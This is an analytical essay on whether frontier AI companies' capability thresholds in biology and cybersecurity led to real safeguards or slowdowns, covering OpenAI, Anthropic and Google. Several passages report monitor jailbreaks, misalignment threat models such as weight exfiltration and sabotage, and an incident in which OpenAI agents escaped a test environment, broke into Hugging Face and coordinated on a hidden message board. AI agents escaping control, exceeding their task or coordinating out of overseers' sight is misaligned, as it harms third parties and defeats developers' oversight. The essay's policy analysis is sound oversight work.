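On 18 June 2025, four weeks after Anthropic activated ASL-3, OpenAI announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected upcoming models to reach High in biology. It was training models to withhold step-by-step laboratory help, running monitors that block risky answers, suspending users who misused its products, and having experts test the whole system by attacking it. Early versions of these protections were already running on o3, which OpenAI had released in April and rated below High.

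ChatGPT agent followed on 17 July. It came from the same family of models as o3, but could also operate a browser, run code and carry out long research tasks on the web. Developers usually publish a safety report, called a system card, with a new model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compares the two models on several biology tests:

| Test | ChatGPT agent against o3 | Human comparison |
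|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | No higher | Both above the average human score of 40% |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Higher | Both below the median expert's 42% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | Both in the same range | Between a strong individual expert (63%) and the experts' consensus (80%) |
| Ten very hard questions that depend on searching the literature | 4 correct, against an average of 1.5 | None given |

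The last row comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested the agent for OpenAI. It found the agent "roughly" at o3's level on tasks where combining several sources helps little, and better on tasks where it helps a lot. SecureBio had picked the ten questions because they rewarded literature searches and o3 usually got them wrong, so the results show a real difference in one skill but exaggerate the overall gap between the agent and o3.

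OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice, and its own quiz trial found no large benefit. It explained that its previous models were "already on the cusp" of High, and that a series of small improvements can carry a model over a threshold even if no single one looks important. This is a good reason to draw a line somewhere, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI drew it between o3 and ChatGPT agent. The two models' similar scores suggest that if OpenAI could not rule out a crossing in July, it would have struggled to rule one out in April. In April, o3 even looked slightly more capable than the table shows. OpenAI originally reported that it scored 43% on the protocol test, just above the median expert, and lowered the score after removing more cases where the model might have found the answers online.

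On this reading, OpenAI declared a possible crossing about three months late, when a fuller set of safeguards was ready. But the agent's tools offer another explanation, since adding tools can make a product more dangerous even if the underlying model has barely improved. SecureBio's virologists found that the agent gave more accurate citations, turned up information from obscure publications, and could handle background research, experimental design and protocols in a single request. SecureBio thought some of these abilities were new and would be particularly useful to a malicious actor. Seven other experts thought the agent might compress days of research into minutes, though they also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. Anthropic's activation in May may also have made it easier for OpenAI to act without confirming that the threshold had been crossed.

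The July decision is therefore easy to defend, although the April rating of o3 is less so. However, OpenAI had already put early protections on o3 without a High rating, so it had less to gain from a late declaration than the dates suggest. Those protections also count against the idea that OpenAI waited to act until its framework required it.

OpenAI clearly did some of its preparation with the threshold in mind. It wrote that it had expanded its work with biosecurity experts "in anticipation of reaching a High capability threshold", and that the safeguards built on more than a year of effort. OpenAI's first framework dates from December 2023, so the work could have begun in response to that framework, as case B requires. But OpenAI made these statements to justify a launch, and it has not published a schedule showing what it had planned to build without the threshold.

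The finished system checked all of the agent's traffic in two stages. A fast classifier flagged biology conversations, and a slower reasoning model decided whether the content was too dangerous to show. The second stage caught 84% of the dangerous material in a deliberately difficult test set. In four rounds of attacks on early versions, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found seven universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI patched them all. OpenAI was still building a programme to give vetted biologists fuller access when it launched the agent. Like Anthropic's filters, these safeguards seem to have been finished close to the launch, as one would expect if OpenAI had planned the work around the launch date.

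### Cybersecurity: from 27% to 76% in three months

OpenAI's models improved much faster in cybersecurity. One of OpenAI's tests uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a system to find hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, scored 76% in November. OpenAI reported these scores on 10 December in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), where it said it was planning "as though each new model" might reach High.

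Planning for High did not mean rating each model as High. OpenAI kept both GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and its successor, GPT-5.2-Codex, below the threshold and added safeguards over the same months:

| Model | Cyber rating | Safeguards against cyber misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 18 November 2025 | Below High | Training to refuse malware requests; monitoring and enforcement carried over from GPT-5-Codex and still expanding |
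| GPT-5.2-Codex, 18 December 2025 | Below High | The same monitoring and enforcement; broader training against malware, credential theft and chained attacks; a pilot of trusted access for defenders |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February 2026 | Treated as High | Further training; a two-stage monitor for prompts, tool use and answers; strikes against accounts; identity checks for frequent users of riskier functions; some traffic sent to a weaker model |

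OpenAI based these ratings partly on three tests, each representing a skill it had found in past attacks that did severe harm. The tests were the capture-the-flag challenges, CVE-Bench, which measures how reliably a model finds and exploits real flaws in web applications, and Cyber Range, in which the model attacks a simulated network from start to finish. OpenAI rated a model below High if it failed any of them. If a model did well on all three, OpenAI could no longer rule High out, but it did not consider the results enough to confirm that rating, because none of the tests includes the active defences of a well-protected target.

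GPT-5.1-Codex-Max provides some of the best public evidence that a threshold led OpenAI to prepare before a model crossed it. Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, found that it solved none of six hard challenges and would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which administers the framework, agreed that the model was below High. The group expected a later model to cross the threshold, and according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), it recommended harder tests and faster investment in cyber safeguards. The recommendation doesn't prove that managers moved staff or money, but OpenAI later described the February safeguards as the result of an "intensive, months-long" effort across the company.

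GPT-5.2-Codex came much closer to the threshold. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) explains that the model made too many occasional mistakes to carry out attacks at scale. Seven weeks later, OpenAI found that GPT-5.3-Codex had passed all three tests. The results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) show how much had changed:

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
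| Capture-the-flag challenges | Equal | Equal |
| CVE-Bench | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range, 15 scenarios | 8 solved | 12 solved |

The CVE-Bench result is a weak basis for changing a rating. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, for 102 attempts, so the difference between 87% and 90% is about three attempts. If 87% was too inconsistent and 90% was good enough, chance could easily decide whether a model passed.

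OpenAI has a better argument in its Cyber Range results. In one scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex found a modified program on a simulated company's server, worked out how it functioned, and used a flaw in it to take control. Earlier models had managed this only when testers gave them the memory addresses they needed. GPT-5.3-Codex was also the first model OpenAI had seen reliably complete an attack over an unstable connection.

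Irregular's results point to an earlier date. On its network attacks, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had succeeded 37% of the time in November, whereas GPT-5.2-Codex reached 79% in December, on a set without the easy challenges. The November testers had not made full use of a technique that lets the model keep working after its memory fills up, so part of the jump may come from better testing. In February, Irregular compared GPT-5.3-Codex with two predecessors that OpenAI had rated below High:

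| Irregular's challenges | GPT-5.2-Thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacks | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Avoiding detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

GPT-5.2-Thinking, a general-purpose model, did at least as well as GPT-5.3-Codex in every category of Irregular's tests. Irregular ran the models with different software, so small gaps mean little. Neither Codex model solved any challenges in Irregular's more realistic set of multi-stage attacks. Still, someone who had only Irregular's results would have concluded that the big improvement came with GPT-5.2.

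The timing of the safeguards is also consistent with a late declaration. Hired attackers began testing the new monitor in December 2025 and finished in January, so OpenAI was probably still testing it when it launched GPT-5.2-Codex on 18 December. A High rating might well have delayed the launch. The evidence doesn't show that this influenced the rating, and the Cyber Range results gave OpenAI a respectable reason to wait. If OpenAI did wait for its safeguards, it probably gained a couple of months at most.

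### How ready were the cyber safeguards?

The monitor still had serious gaps in February. Attackers spent 3,526 hours on it in two campaigns and found six complete universal jailbreaks and 132 cases in which it failed to block something it should have. The UK AI Security Institute built a universal jailbreak in about ten hours, using a single message that usually worked after enough tries.

OpenAI decided not to hold back the launch over the jailbreaks its hired attackers found. It argued that people who got past the monitor would still face other protections, such as account reviews and bans, and that it would fix the gaps as it went. This may be a sensible way to handle cyber misuse, since attackers usually have to come back to the model many times. But the framework's standard for safeguards was loose enough that OpenAI could have counted the same monitor as finished or unfinished.

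The activation did have drawbacks for OpenAI, however. On a difficult test set, only about 24% of the answers the monitor flagged were in the restricted categories, so it was likely to interfere with some legitimate security work. People who often used the riskier functions had to prove their identity to keep access to them. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, Mowshowitz found it odd that OpenAI restricted Codex more than Anthropic restricted Claude Code, its main rival. A company that cared only about winning programmers would have had little reason to accept that disadvantage.

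### The safeguards that OpenAI did not activate

OpenAI's framework also calls for safeguards against misalignment when staff use a model rated High in cybersecurity on a large scale inside the company. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, could use its hacking skill against the developer, for instance by copying its weights to an outside computer or sabotaging research.

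Days after the launch, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. The accusation was more serious than earlier complaints about frameworks because California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January, required OpenAI to follow its own framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was "confident" that it had complied.

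OpenAI had defended itself in the system card, writing that it had "recently realized" that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. Readers might think that every High cyber model needed the misalignment safeguards before internal use. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have this ability, and promised to make the condition explicit in a later version of the framework.

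Several readers rejected this. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the documents were not ambiguous at all. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, another commentator on AI safety, reached the same conclusion. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project and so has a side in the dispute. But Stein-Perlman, who had no stake in the dispute when he wrote *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, already took the cyber threshold to be the trigger for these safeguards.

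OpenAI's condition makes sense as a view of the risk. A model that can break into a computer but can't stay on a task for more than a few hours would have trouble hiding a long campaign of sabotage. In the system card, OpenAI also reported no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex tended to attempt such sabotage. METR had estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could complete tasks that take a person two hours and 42 minutes about half the time, and thought that even 20 hours would be too short for the dangers it was assessing, including models that evade shutdown and acquire resources independently.

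OpenAI decided that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, but admitted that it had no robust test for this. It relied on the judgment of its own experts and on proxies, such as a public benchmark of work in a computer terminal. OpenAI had known about this gap since at least April 2025, when *Updating our Preparedness Framework* listed long-range autonomy as an area where the company was working on threat models and tests.

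However, other evidence suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex could work alone for long periods. In December, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) had reported OpenAI's view that its models were getting better at hacking particularly because they could work alone for longer. The GPT-5.3-Codex system card describes the model's "improved long-horizon autonomy". It also reports that testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make new findings after tens of hours of analysis. The Midas Project argued that the previous, weaker model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. This evidence doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex could have sabotaged OpenAI, but it makes the ability hard to rule out.

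OpenAI therefore used two standards of proof in the same document. It applied the hacking safeguards without definitive evidence of a dangerous ability because it could not rule one out. It also lacked a good test for autonomy, but there it treated the absence of evidence as a reason not to apply safeguards. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as about hacking, it would have had to apply the misalignment safeguards too.

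Those were also the safeguards that OpenAI did not have ready. It had been monitoring its internal use of such models for five months, but only after the fact, so it could detect harm but not prevent it. The company conceded that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, the document in which it shows that its protections are sufficient.

This is stronger evidence for the critics than the date of either activation. On the broader reading, OpenAI would have had to finish better internal monitoring or keep its staff from using its most capable coding model at scale, and either could have been expensive. The trigger would then have been binding, as in case C. Anthropic made a similar change to its insider-threat requirement in May 2025, and both companies narrowed a demanding rule just as it was about to apply. Anthropic at least amended its policy before the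 launch, whereas OpenAI left its text unchanged and explained on launch day what it had meant.

The explanation may be innocent. People often discover that a rule is badly worded only when they first have to use it, and the drafters may have had long-range autonomy in mind all along. Drafts or internal messages from before April 2025 could show whether they did, but OpenAI has not published any.

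### What came of the dispute

In February, the California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. No public ruling on the Midas Project's accusation appears to have followed. Gallagher puts the maximum penalty under Senate Bill 53 at $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company valued at $730 billion.

The argument about autonomy became outdated in July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They reportedly worked independently for days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said OpenAI could no longer use its February defence and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*). When asked whether the models had reached Critical, OpenAI did not answer directly and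 promised a technical report. It first rated a model Critical in September, with Astra.

The attack shows that the narrower reading gained OpenAI little time. Within about five months, the company had models with the missing ability, and its protections for internal use had failed to contain them. These models were newer and more capable than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the attack does not show that OpenAI was wrong about that model. In the same month as the attack, OpenAI described another internal model, designed to work alone for very long periods, whose unwanted behaviour its existing evaluations had not captured. Staff noticed the behaviour because they were using the model in a limited and monitored way, which suggests that the monitoring was useful even though OpenAI had not considered it adequate in February.

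California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public, and that it missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that the state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations. If a court accepts these allegations, OpenAI will be liable under ordinary state law for weak internal safeguards, whatever its framework required.

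OpenAI was also preparing another version of its framework by August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). It could use that version to write down the autonomy condition and a test for it.

### Google's early warnings

Google DeepMind's alert thresholds let it respond to a warning without claiming that a model is already dangerous. OpenAI had no separate category for uncertain cases, so it had to apply its High rating to models that might not meet the criteria. In principle, a separate category makes it easier to act before a danger is confirmed, although a warning gives Google time without specifying how the company must use it.

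A warning is also useful only if Google tests a model before people can use it. Gallagher describes a dispute about this from February 2026. On 12 February, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 reasons for longer. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance."

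When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. After a second inquiry, the spokesperson added that Google had run further safety tests and that these supported the decision to launch. The following week, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along, and that the public had used the new model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor.

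Google did not confirm this, and the benchmark result is weaker evidence than it looks. ARC-AGI-2 does not measure skill with weapons or hacking, and a model can do better on reasoning puzzles just because it has more time to think. Google may also have run every test that mattered before the launch. Even so, it is hard to describe a score that more than doubles as anything but a material increase in performance. Google first relied on old tests, then gave a second answer without any results that outsiders could check. If the new tests had set off an alert, the public would not have known whether Google received it before or after the launch.

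## Has a threshold ever forced a developer to stop or slow down?

One threshold has forced a developer to slow down, at least in part. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It did not have all the safeguards for such a model in place, so it paused a significant part of its work on Astra until it did. But OpenAI had started slowing down some weeks earlier, after its models broke into Hugging Face, so the threshold can't account for the whole delay. No earlier threshold activation had visibly led to a pause like this.

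| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 to 21 July | OpenAI detects its agents' activity, connects it to the break-in at Hugging Face and discloses it |
| After the break-in | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical for Astra, and pauses work on the model that falls short of new security controls |
| 18 August | OpenAI still has its largest planned training run on hold |
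| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run |
| 1 September | OpenAI declares that Astra meets the Critical threshold and that its safeguards are sufficient |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |

### What the break-in had already stopped

Most of the activity in July came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls it Internal Model 1 and describes it as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's best public model at the time. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, but Astra did not. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July, it said it was imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity".

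According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error, on the latest models it intended to release. This pause covered some of Astra's training.

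OpenAI's posts do not give dates for the two-week pause. The company connected its models to the break-in on 20 July and reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August, so a pause that began by 23 July would have ended before OpenAI reached that conclusion. In its post of 1 September, OpenAI said it had paused after the incident to harden its training infrastructure. The threshold therefore probably did not cause the pause, which was the setback that headlines mentioned most.

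OpenAI encouraged a different impression by telling journalists that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" and offering the pause as evidence that it was "pacing model development", according to Forlini's (2026) report for Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. The company had a reason to prefer this account, since slowing down under a policy that foresaw the danger looks better than slowing down after losing control of a model. Forlini also wrote that OpenAI had determined that Astra was Critical, but on 18 August the company had said only that it might be.

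### What the finding on 7 August added

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the finding the morning after the company made it, based on a few days of tests and expert opinion. OpenAI said it would pause internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and would monitor everything Astra did as an agent.

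The two causes are easiest to tell apart in the monitoring. By 18 August, OpenAI required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or testing, whether or not the model might be Critical. Because of the finding, OpenAI extended the monitoring to all other tool use, but only for Astra.

The finding also led to tighter protection of Astra's weights. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that Astra models had to pass new alignment tests before staff could use them, and that at first only a restricted group could. OpenAI applied its strictest security to all work involving Astra and to other cyber-related work. On 18 August, eleven days after the announcement, a significant number of these projects had yet to move into environments that met the new standard.

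| Measure | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Stop on running advanced models with code or internet tools | Break-in |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Break-in |
| Monitoring of training and tests that involve tools, for models at Sol's level and above | Mostly the break-in |
| Monitoring of all other tool use by Astra | Astra finding |
| Pause on Astra work that fell short of the new controls | Astra finding, although OpenAI had begun some of the controls after the break-in |
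| Hold on the largest training run | Both |

The delay to the largest run is the hardest to attribute to either the break-in or the threshold. OpenAI said it was holding the run back while it used smaller ones to study how models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. One would expect those concerns after the break-in. But the large runs it held back were for future versions of Astra, and the framework requires safeguards while a Critical model is being developed. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August, three weeks after the finding, once it had the new requirements in place. It kept some smaller experimental runs on hold.

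It is also unclear how much training time OpenAI lost to the hold. In August, it called the run "planned", which suggests the run had not begun, but in September it wrote of restarting a run it had paused. If the run was not due to start until late August, OpenAI lost little time.

### How long, and at what price?

OpenAI said on 1 September that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It had not announced a release date beforehand, so nobody outside the company can measure the delay directly. The finding was made on the night of 6 August and the model came out on 3 September, so the finding delayed the release by four weeks at most. The delay was probably shorter, because OpenAI would have spent some of that time on ordinary testing before the launch.

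OpenAI estimated that ongoing monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing a task needs, though the figure varies widely between tasks. A task that takes 100 units of computing then needs 120, so a company with a fixed stock of chips can do about 17% less of that work. OpenAI would have needed most of this extra computing even without the Astra finding, because the rule for training and tests also covered Sol.

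The safeguards on the public version of Astra had further drawbacks. OpenAI checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs of misalignment whenever a customer uses it with tools, which the company says has a "significant compute cost". It warned that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. At launch, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cyber abilities. These drawbacks are easier to attribute to the threshold because OpenAI describes the safeguards as its response to a model at this level, although it based the monitor that runs the checks on one it had built for its own staff.

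OpenAI has not published a total cost. It described "great cost and delays to frontier research" and said it had moved staff to security, safety and alignment, but not how many. Forlini cites experts' estimate that computing for the break-in investigation cost $4 million to $15 million, but that cost is unrelated to Astra.

### Would OpenAI have slowed down anyway?

Two days before the announcement, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told the Black Hat security conference that the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A sceptic could say that OpenAI announced a possible threshold crossing when the required response was already under way, as critics suspect happens with thresholds in general.

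OpenAI had other reasons to slow down. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought more researchers would have followed without a pause. It also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the pause as keeping an old promise to act if models' abilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". That reason would apply with or without a formal threshold. Both leading companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and another escape would have been very bad for OpenAI's prospects.

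In the earlier worked example, a forced delay favoured the view that a threshold had prompted real work by four to one. Astra's delay is much weaker evidence, because a company whose models have just attacked another company is likely to slow down regardless of its policy. Suppose, again using invented figures, that the chance of a slowdown was 90% if the threshold mattered and 70% if it didn't. The ratio would be about 1.3, which would move someone from even odds to only 56%.

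The timing of the announcement is better evidence. OpenAI had only preliminary results on 7 August, and its framework allows the Safety Advisory Group to ask for more research before deciding. The company could have kept testing, finished the safeguards and announced everything together on 1 September. It had announced the High ratings for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex on launch day, when most of the safeguards were already running. This time it announced that it was unsure while much of its own work still fell short of the required safeguards, and it stopped that work.

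The line between Sol and Astra is also easier to defend than the ones OpenAI drew in 2025 and early 2026, when the models on either side of the threshold had similar scores on several tests. Astra was clearly better than its predecessor:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular's attacks on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Irregular's long attack scenarios, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
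| OpenAI's test of breaking through components like those in its own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Working out how programs function without their source code, in four tries | 68.7% | 99.2% |

OpenAI's experts also had Astra try to break into a widely used browser and an operating system, supervising it without giving it any ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of the browser that lacked some usual protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. Within 12 hours, it had also found a way to take full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account.

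These results fit the Critical definition well but not perfectly. The definition refers to "many" hardened critical systems, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have cited that finding to keep Astra at High, but it rated the model Critical. By September, however, it had less to lose from that rating because it considered the safeguards finished.

The threshold probably widened a slowdown that had already begun and made it stricter for Astra. It's harder to say what effect the same finding would have had without the break-in. By 7 August, OpenAI had already spent more than two weeks repairing its research environment, so the break-in may have shortened the delay that the threshold caused. But OpenAI also learned from the break-in that its old controls did not work, and it might otherwise have judged them good enough for Astra and paused nothing.

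### "Halt further development"

If a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". OpenAI adopted this wording in April 2025, and wrote in the same document that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models became Critical. It had not done so by September, when it rated Astra Critical. The post giving that rating still linked to the April 2025 update, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* had reported two weeks earlier that the company was still working on a new version.

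OpenAI did publish some requirements outside the framework. In its posts of 7 and 18 August, it listed the kinds of controls it wanted for Astra, such as isolation from the internet, limits on access and constant monitoring. In its 1 September post, it said the safeguards must robustly prevent malicious users from exploiting unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, and quickly detect and contain serious harm that the model might cause on its own.

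These aims and types of measure do not specify how often a safeguard may fail or what evidence would show that one was inadequate, so they arguably fall short of a Critical standard. OpenAI may have a more exact standard internally. The system card summarises an internal Safeguards Report, which the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leaders used when they decided that the protections were sufficient for launch. OpenAI withheld some details that might help attackers. On 18 November, eleven weeks after Astra's public release, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards from research to release.

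The clause requires OpenAI to specify a standard but doesn't say it must publish one. Whether the partial pause complied therefore depends on when the clause began to apply and when a standard existed. OpenAI can defend itself on either point.

OpenAI could argue that the halt clause applies only to a model that has reached Critical, and that it did not conclude Astra had done so until 1 September. It declared the safeguards sufficient the same day, so the halt would have lasted no time. That argument is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's practice at the High threshold, where it treated models as having reached High when it could not rule that out. The framework also calls for extra safeguards during development when OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical, although the halt clause does not mention forecasts.

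Alternatively, OpenAI could say that the controls it listed on 7 August were the standard. It would then have met the condition for continuing development on the day it announced its doubts, and would only have had to keep Astra out of environments that fell short of that standard, which is very close to what it did. But on 18 August the company wrote that it had spent the weeks since the break-in defining its new security requirements and had started to put them in place. Some training of Astra continued in the meantime, so OpenAI seems to have been working out the standard while development went on.

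A natural reading of "halt" would have required more than OpenAI did. Still, a complete halt might have been a poor way to reduce the danger, because OpenAI needed to run Astra to find out whether it was Critical and whether the safeguards worked. It moved safety and alignment projects into the secure environments first. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group will also try to recommend steps that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which favours a partial pause. But that general aim can't easily override a specific instruction to stop.

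Under the more lenient readings, the clause has little force, because a company can end a halt by writing a standard whose contents it decides. OpenAI cleared Astra for release with the same loose test it uses for High models. Stein-Perlman had warned in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that this test would seem to fit any level of danger. As in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI interpreted its own rule when the rule became burdensome, though this time it still accepted some of the burden.

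### Had an earlier model already crossed?

Some critics thought the halt should have begun in July. Nolan reported on 25 July that Nathan Calvin of Encode thought the unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack looked "awfully like" one that met the Critical criteria. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought a plain reading of the framework supported this. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, argued that if the attack did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how its threshold worked.

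Johnston also saw how OpenAI might disagree. A model can reach the Critical threshold by developing zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened systems, and the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have been severe enough. He suggested that the threshold might require an attack that gives deep control of an operating system, which Astra later achieved in testing.

The critics' argument is stronger under the second route to Critical, which requires a model to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Internal Model 1's goal was to solve a set of hacking exercises. Nobody told it to attack Hugging Face, but its agents found unknown flaws there, combined them and gained administrator-level access to several clusters of servers.

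Even this leaves room for doubt. The agents got their first access with passwords or keys that people had left exposed online, so Hugging Face was not hardened in every respect. Many agents also pooled their discoveries on a hidden message board, which OpenAI thought had made them far more capable than any one agent alone. The framework doesn't specify whether a threshold refers to what one copy of a model can do or what hundreds can do together. Counting only one copy would be odd for a threshold about catastrophic attacks, since an attacker could run many.

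OpenAI gave Nolan no direct answer. On 28 July, the company said it would take the matter to its Safety and Security Committee and Safety Advisory Group under the framework once its review was complete. On 7 August, it wrote that it had assessed previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. In September, it called Astra the first model it was "designating" as Critical. This implies that it had not given Internal Model 1 that rating, but the statement does not explain why. OpenAI does not appear to have published a rating for Internal Model 1.

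A Critical rating would have made little difference to Internal Model 1, because OpenAI had already deactivated it, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access. But the rating would have embarrassed OpenAI by showing that it had developed and tested a Critical model without the safeguards its framework requires during development, and that it had reason to halt before Astra. If the critics were right, the company applied the threshold at least two weeks late, and then only to a model that had not yet caused any harm.

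### Restraint without a trigger

OpenAI shut down Internal Model 1 and stopped risky work in its research clusters in response to an attack on a real company. The shutdown was the strongest measure it took against any model that summer. OpenAI did not announce that any threshold required either step.

Anthropic has also held back without an obvious trigger. In June 2026, it released a safer version of Mythos, its most cyber-capable model. Dianne Penn, its head of product management, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with the release. Anthropic had removed the cyber threshold from its policy in 2024 and dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, so this caution probably came more from the company's judgment at the time than from a threshold it had set in advance. Its extra biology filters for the public version of Mythos 5 were a similar case.

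When a company can restrain itself in this way, a delay that coincides with a threshold is weaker evidence that the threshold caused it. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the company's pause and argued that "pacing" means developers giving themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, either by choice or because they have to. A voluntary slowdown would serve the public as well as a required one in August 2026. But a company that slows down by choice might not do so under more competitive pressure, and a binding trigger is supposed to ensure that it does.

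Both companies had found that their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during testing. That August, OpenAI, which still had a halt clause, paused some of its work. Anthropic, which had dropped its equivalent, said on 14 August that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. This difference is what one would expect if written commitments matter, but the comparison is rough. OpenAI's models had broken out of a closed environment, whereas Anthropic had given its models internet access by mistake, so OpenAI had more to repair. Anthropic also argued that its safeguards already prevented the behaviour that had led OpenAI to pause.

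No other launch or training run is publicly known to have been delayed because of a capability threshold. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described Astra as possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns, and Forlini reported that OpenAI had never before paused development for safety reasons. Companies may have quietly postponed other launches to allow more time for work on safeguards.

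## What happened when the required safeguards were out of reach?

OpenAI needed less than four weeks to get Astra's safeguards to a standard it accepted. Anthropic expected its higher thresholds to require security that could take years to build. In February 2026, before it had found that any model needed this security, Anthropic removed the security requirement and the commitment to pause from its policy. In November it announced that it had met a threshold very similar to one of the old ones, but its policy no longer required it to pause until that security was in place.

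### Why ASL-4 would have been a binding trigger

The 2025 versions of Anthropic's policy had two thresholds above those that required ASL-3. CBRN-4 covered help to expert weapons teams, and AI R&D-5 covered AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress. Anthropic never fully specified the ASL-4 safeguards. According to Karnofsky, people generally read the policy as requiring the company to protect its weights from state-backed programmes, and perhaps to keep those programmes from jailbreaking its models. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching these thresholds within two years.

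Karnofsky saw only two ways to have such defences ready in time. Anthropic could pause development, potentially for years, or prioritise security so heavily that it could offer its models only in very limited settings. As a hypothetical example, if the company wanted to launch in month 10 but the safeguards would not be ready until month 40, following the policy would delay the launch by two and a half years.

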